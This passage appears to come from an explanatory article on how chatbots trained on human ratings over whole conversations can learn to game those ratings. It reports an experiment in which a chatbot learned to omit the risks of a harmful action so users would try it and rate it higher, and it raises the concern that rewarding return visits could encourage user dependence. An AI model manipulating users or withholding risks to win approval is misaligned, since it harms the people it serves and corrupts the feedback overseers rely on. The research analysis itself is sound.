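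### What training over whole conversations would change

A longer horizon could let a chatbot learn from what happens after a reply, such as whether its advice worked, but it would also make the constant matter again. To partly remedy this, Knox and colleagues suggest adding imaginary steps after the end of a task, each with a reward of 0, to the behaviour that people compare. In simulated mazes, this moved the best actions' scores closer to 0 but not all the way. A method that learns a true reward from regret would be more consistent, but they say it is still difficult to apply to tasks as complex as conversation.

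Williams and colleagues tested two-turn conversations. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. The model was changing users to get better ratings, although the researchers call the setup unrealistic. Training over as many as ten turns didn't make the behaviour significantly worse, but the training was unstable, so we can infer little from it about what a better algorithm would do.

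OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction could help or harm, depending on how it measures satisfaction. At Meta, new users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A company could reward return visits directly, but people may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because they have become dependent on it. Rewarding dependence would resemble a positive circuit, in which an agent repeats a loop of actions to collect reward instead of reaching its goal. So far this is only an analogy with robots in mazes, because none of these experiments trained a chatbot on return visits.

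Han and colleagues measured with real users that a learner can raise a person's approval while doing its task less well. The evidence is weaker for the more specific claim that a chatbot can single out susceptible people, since it comes only from simulations. It is also unknown whether users, like the dog trainers, judge a reply against what they have come to expect. If they do, a thumbs-up from someone used to a poor chatbot is weaker evidence of a good reply than one from someone used to a good chatbot, and adding the two together would mix different standards. Researchers could test this by showing people the same reply after different earlier conversations and comparing their ratings, as MacGlashan and colleagues did with the virtual dog's step to the left.
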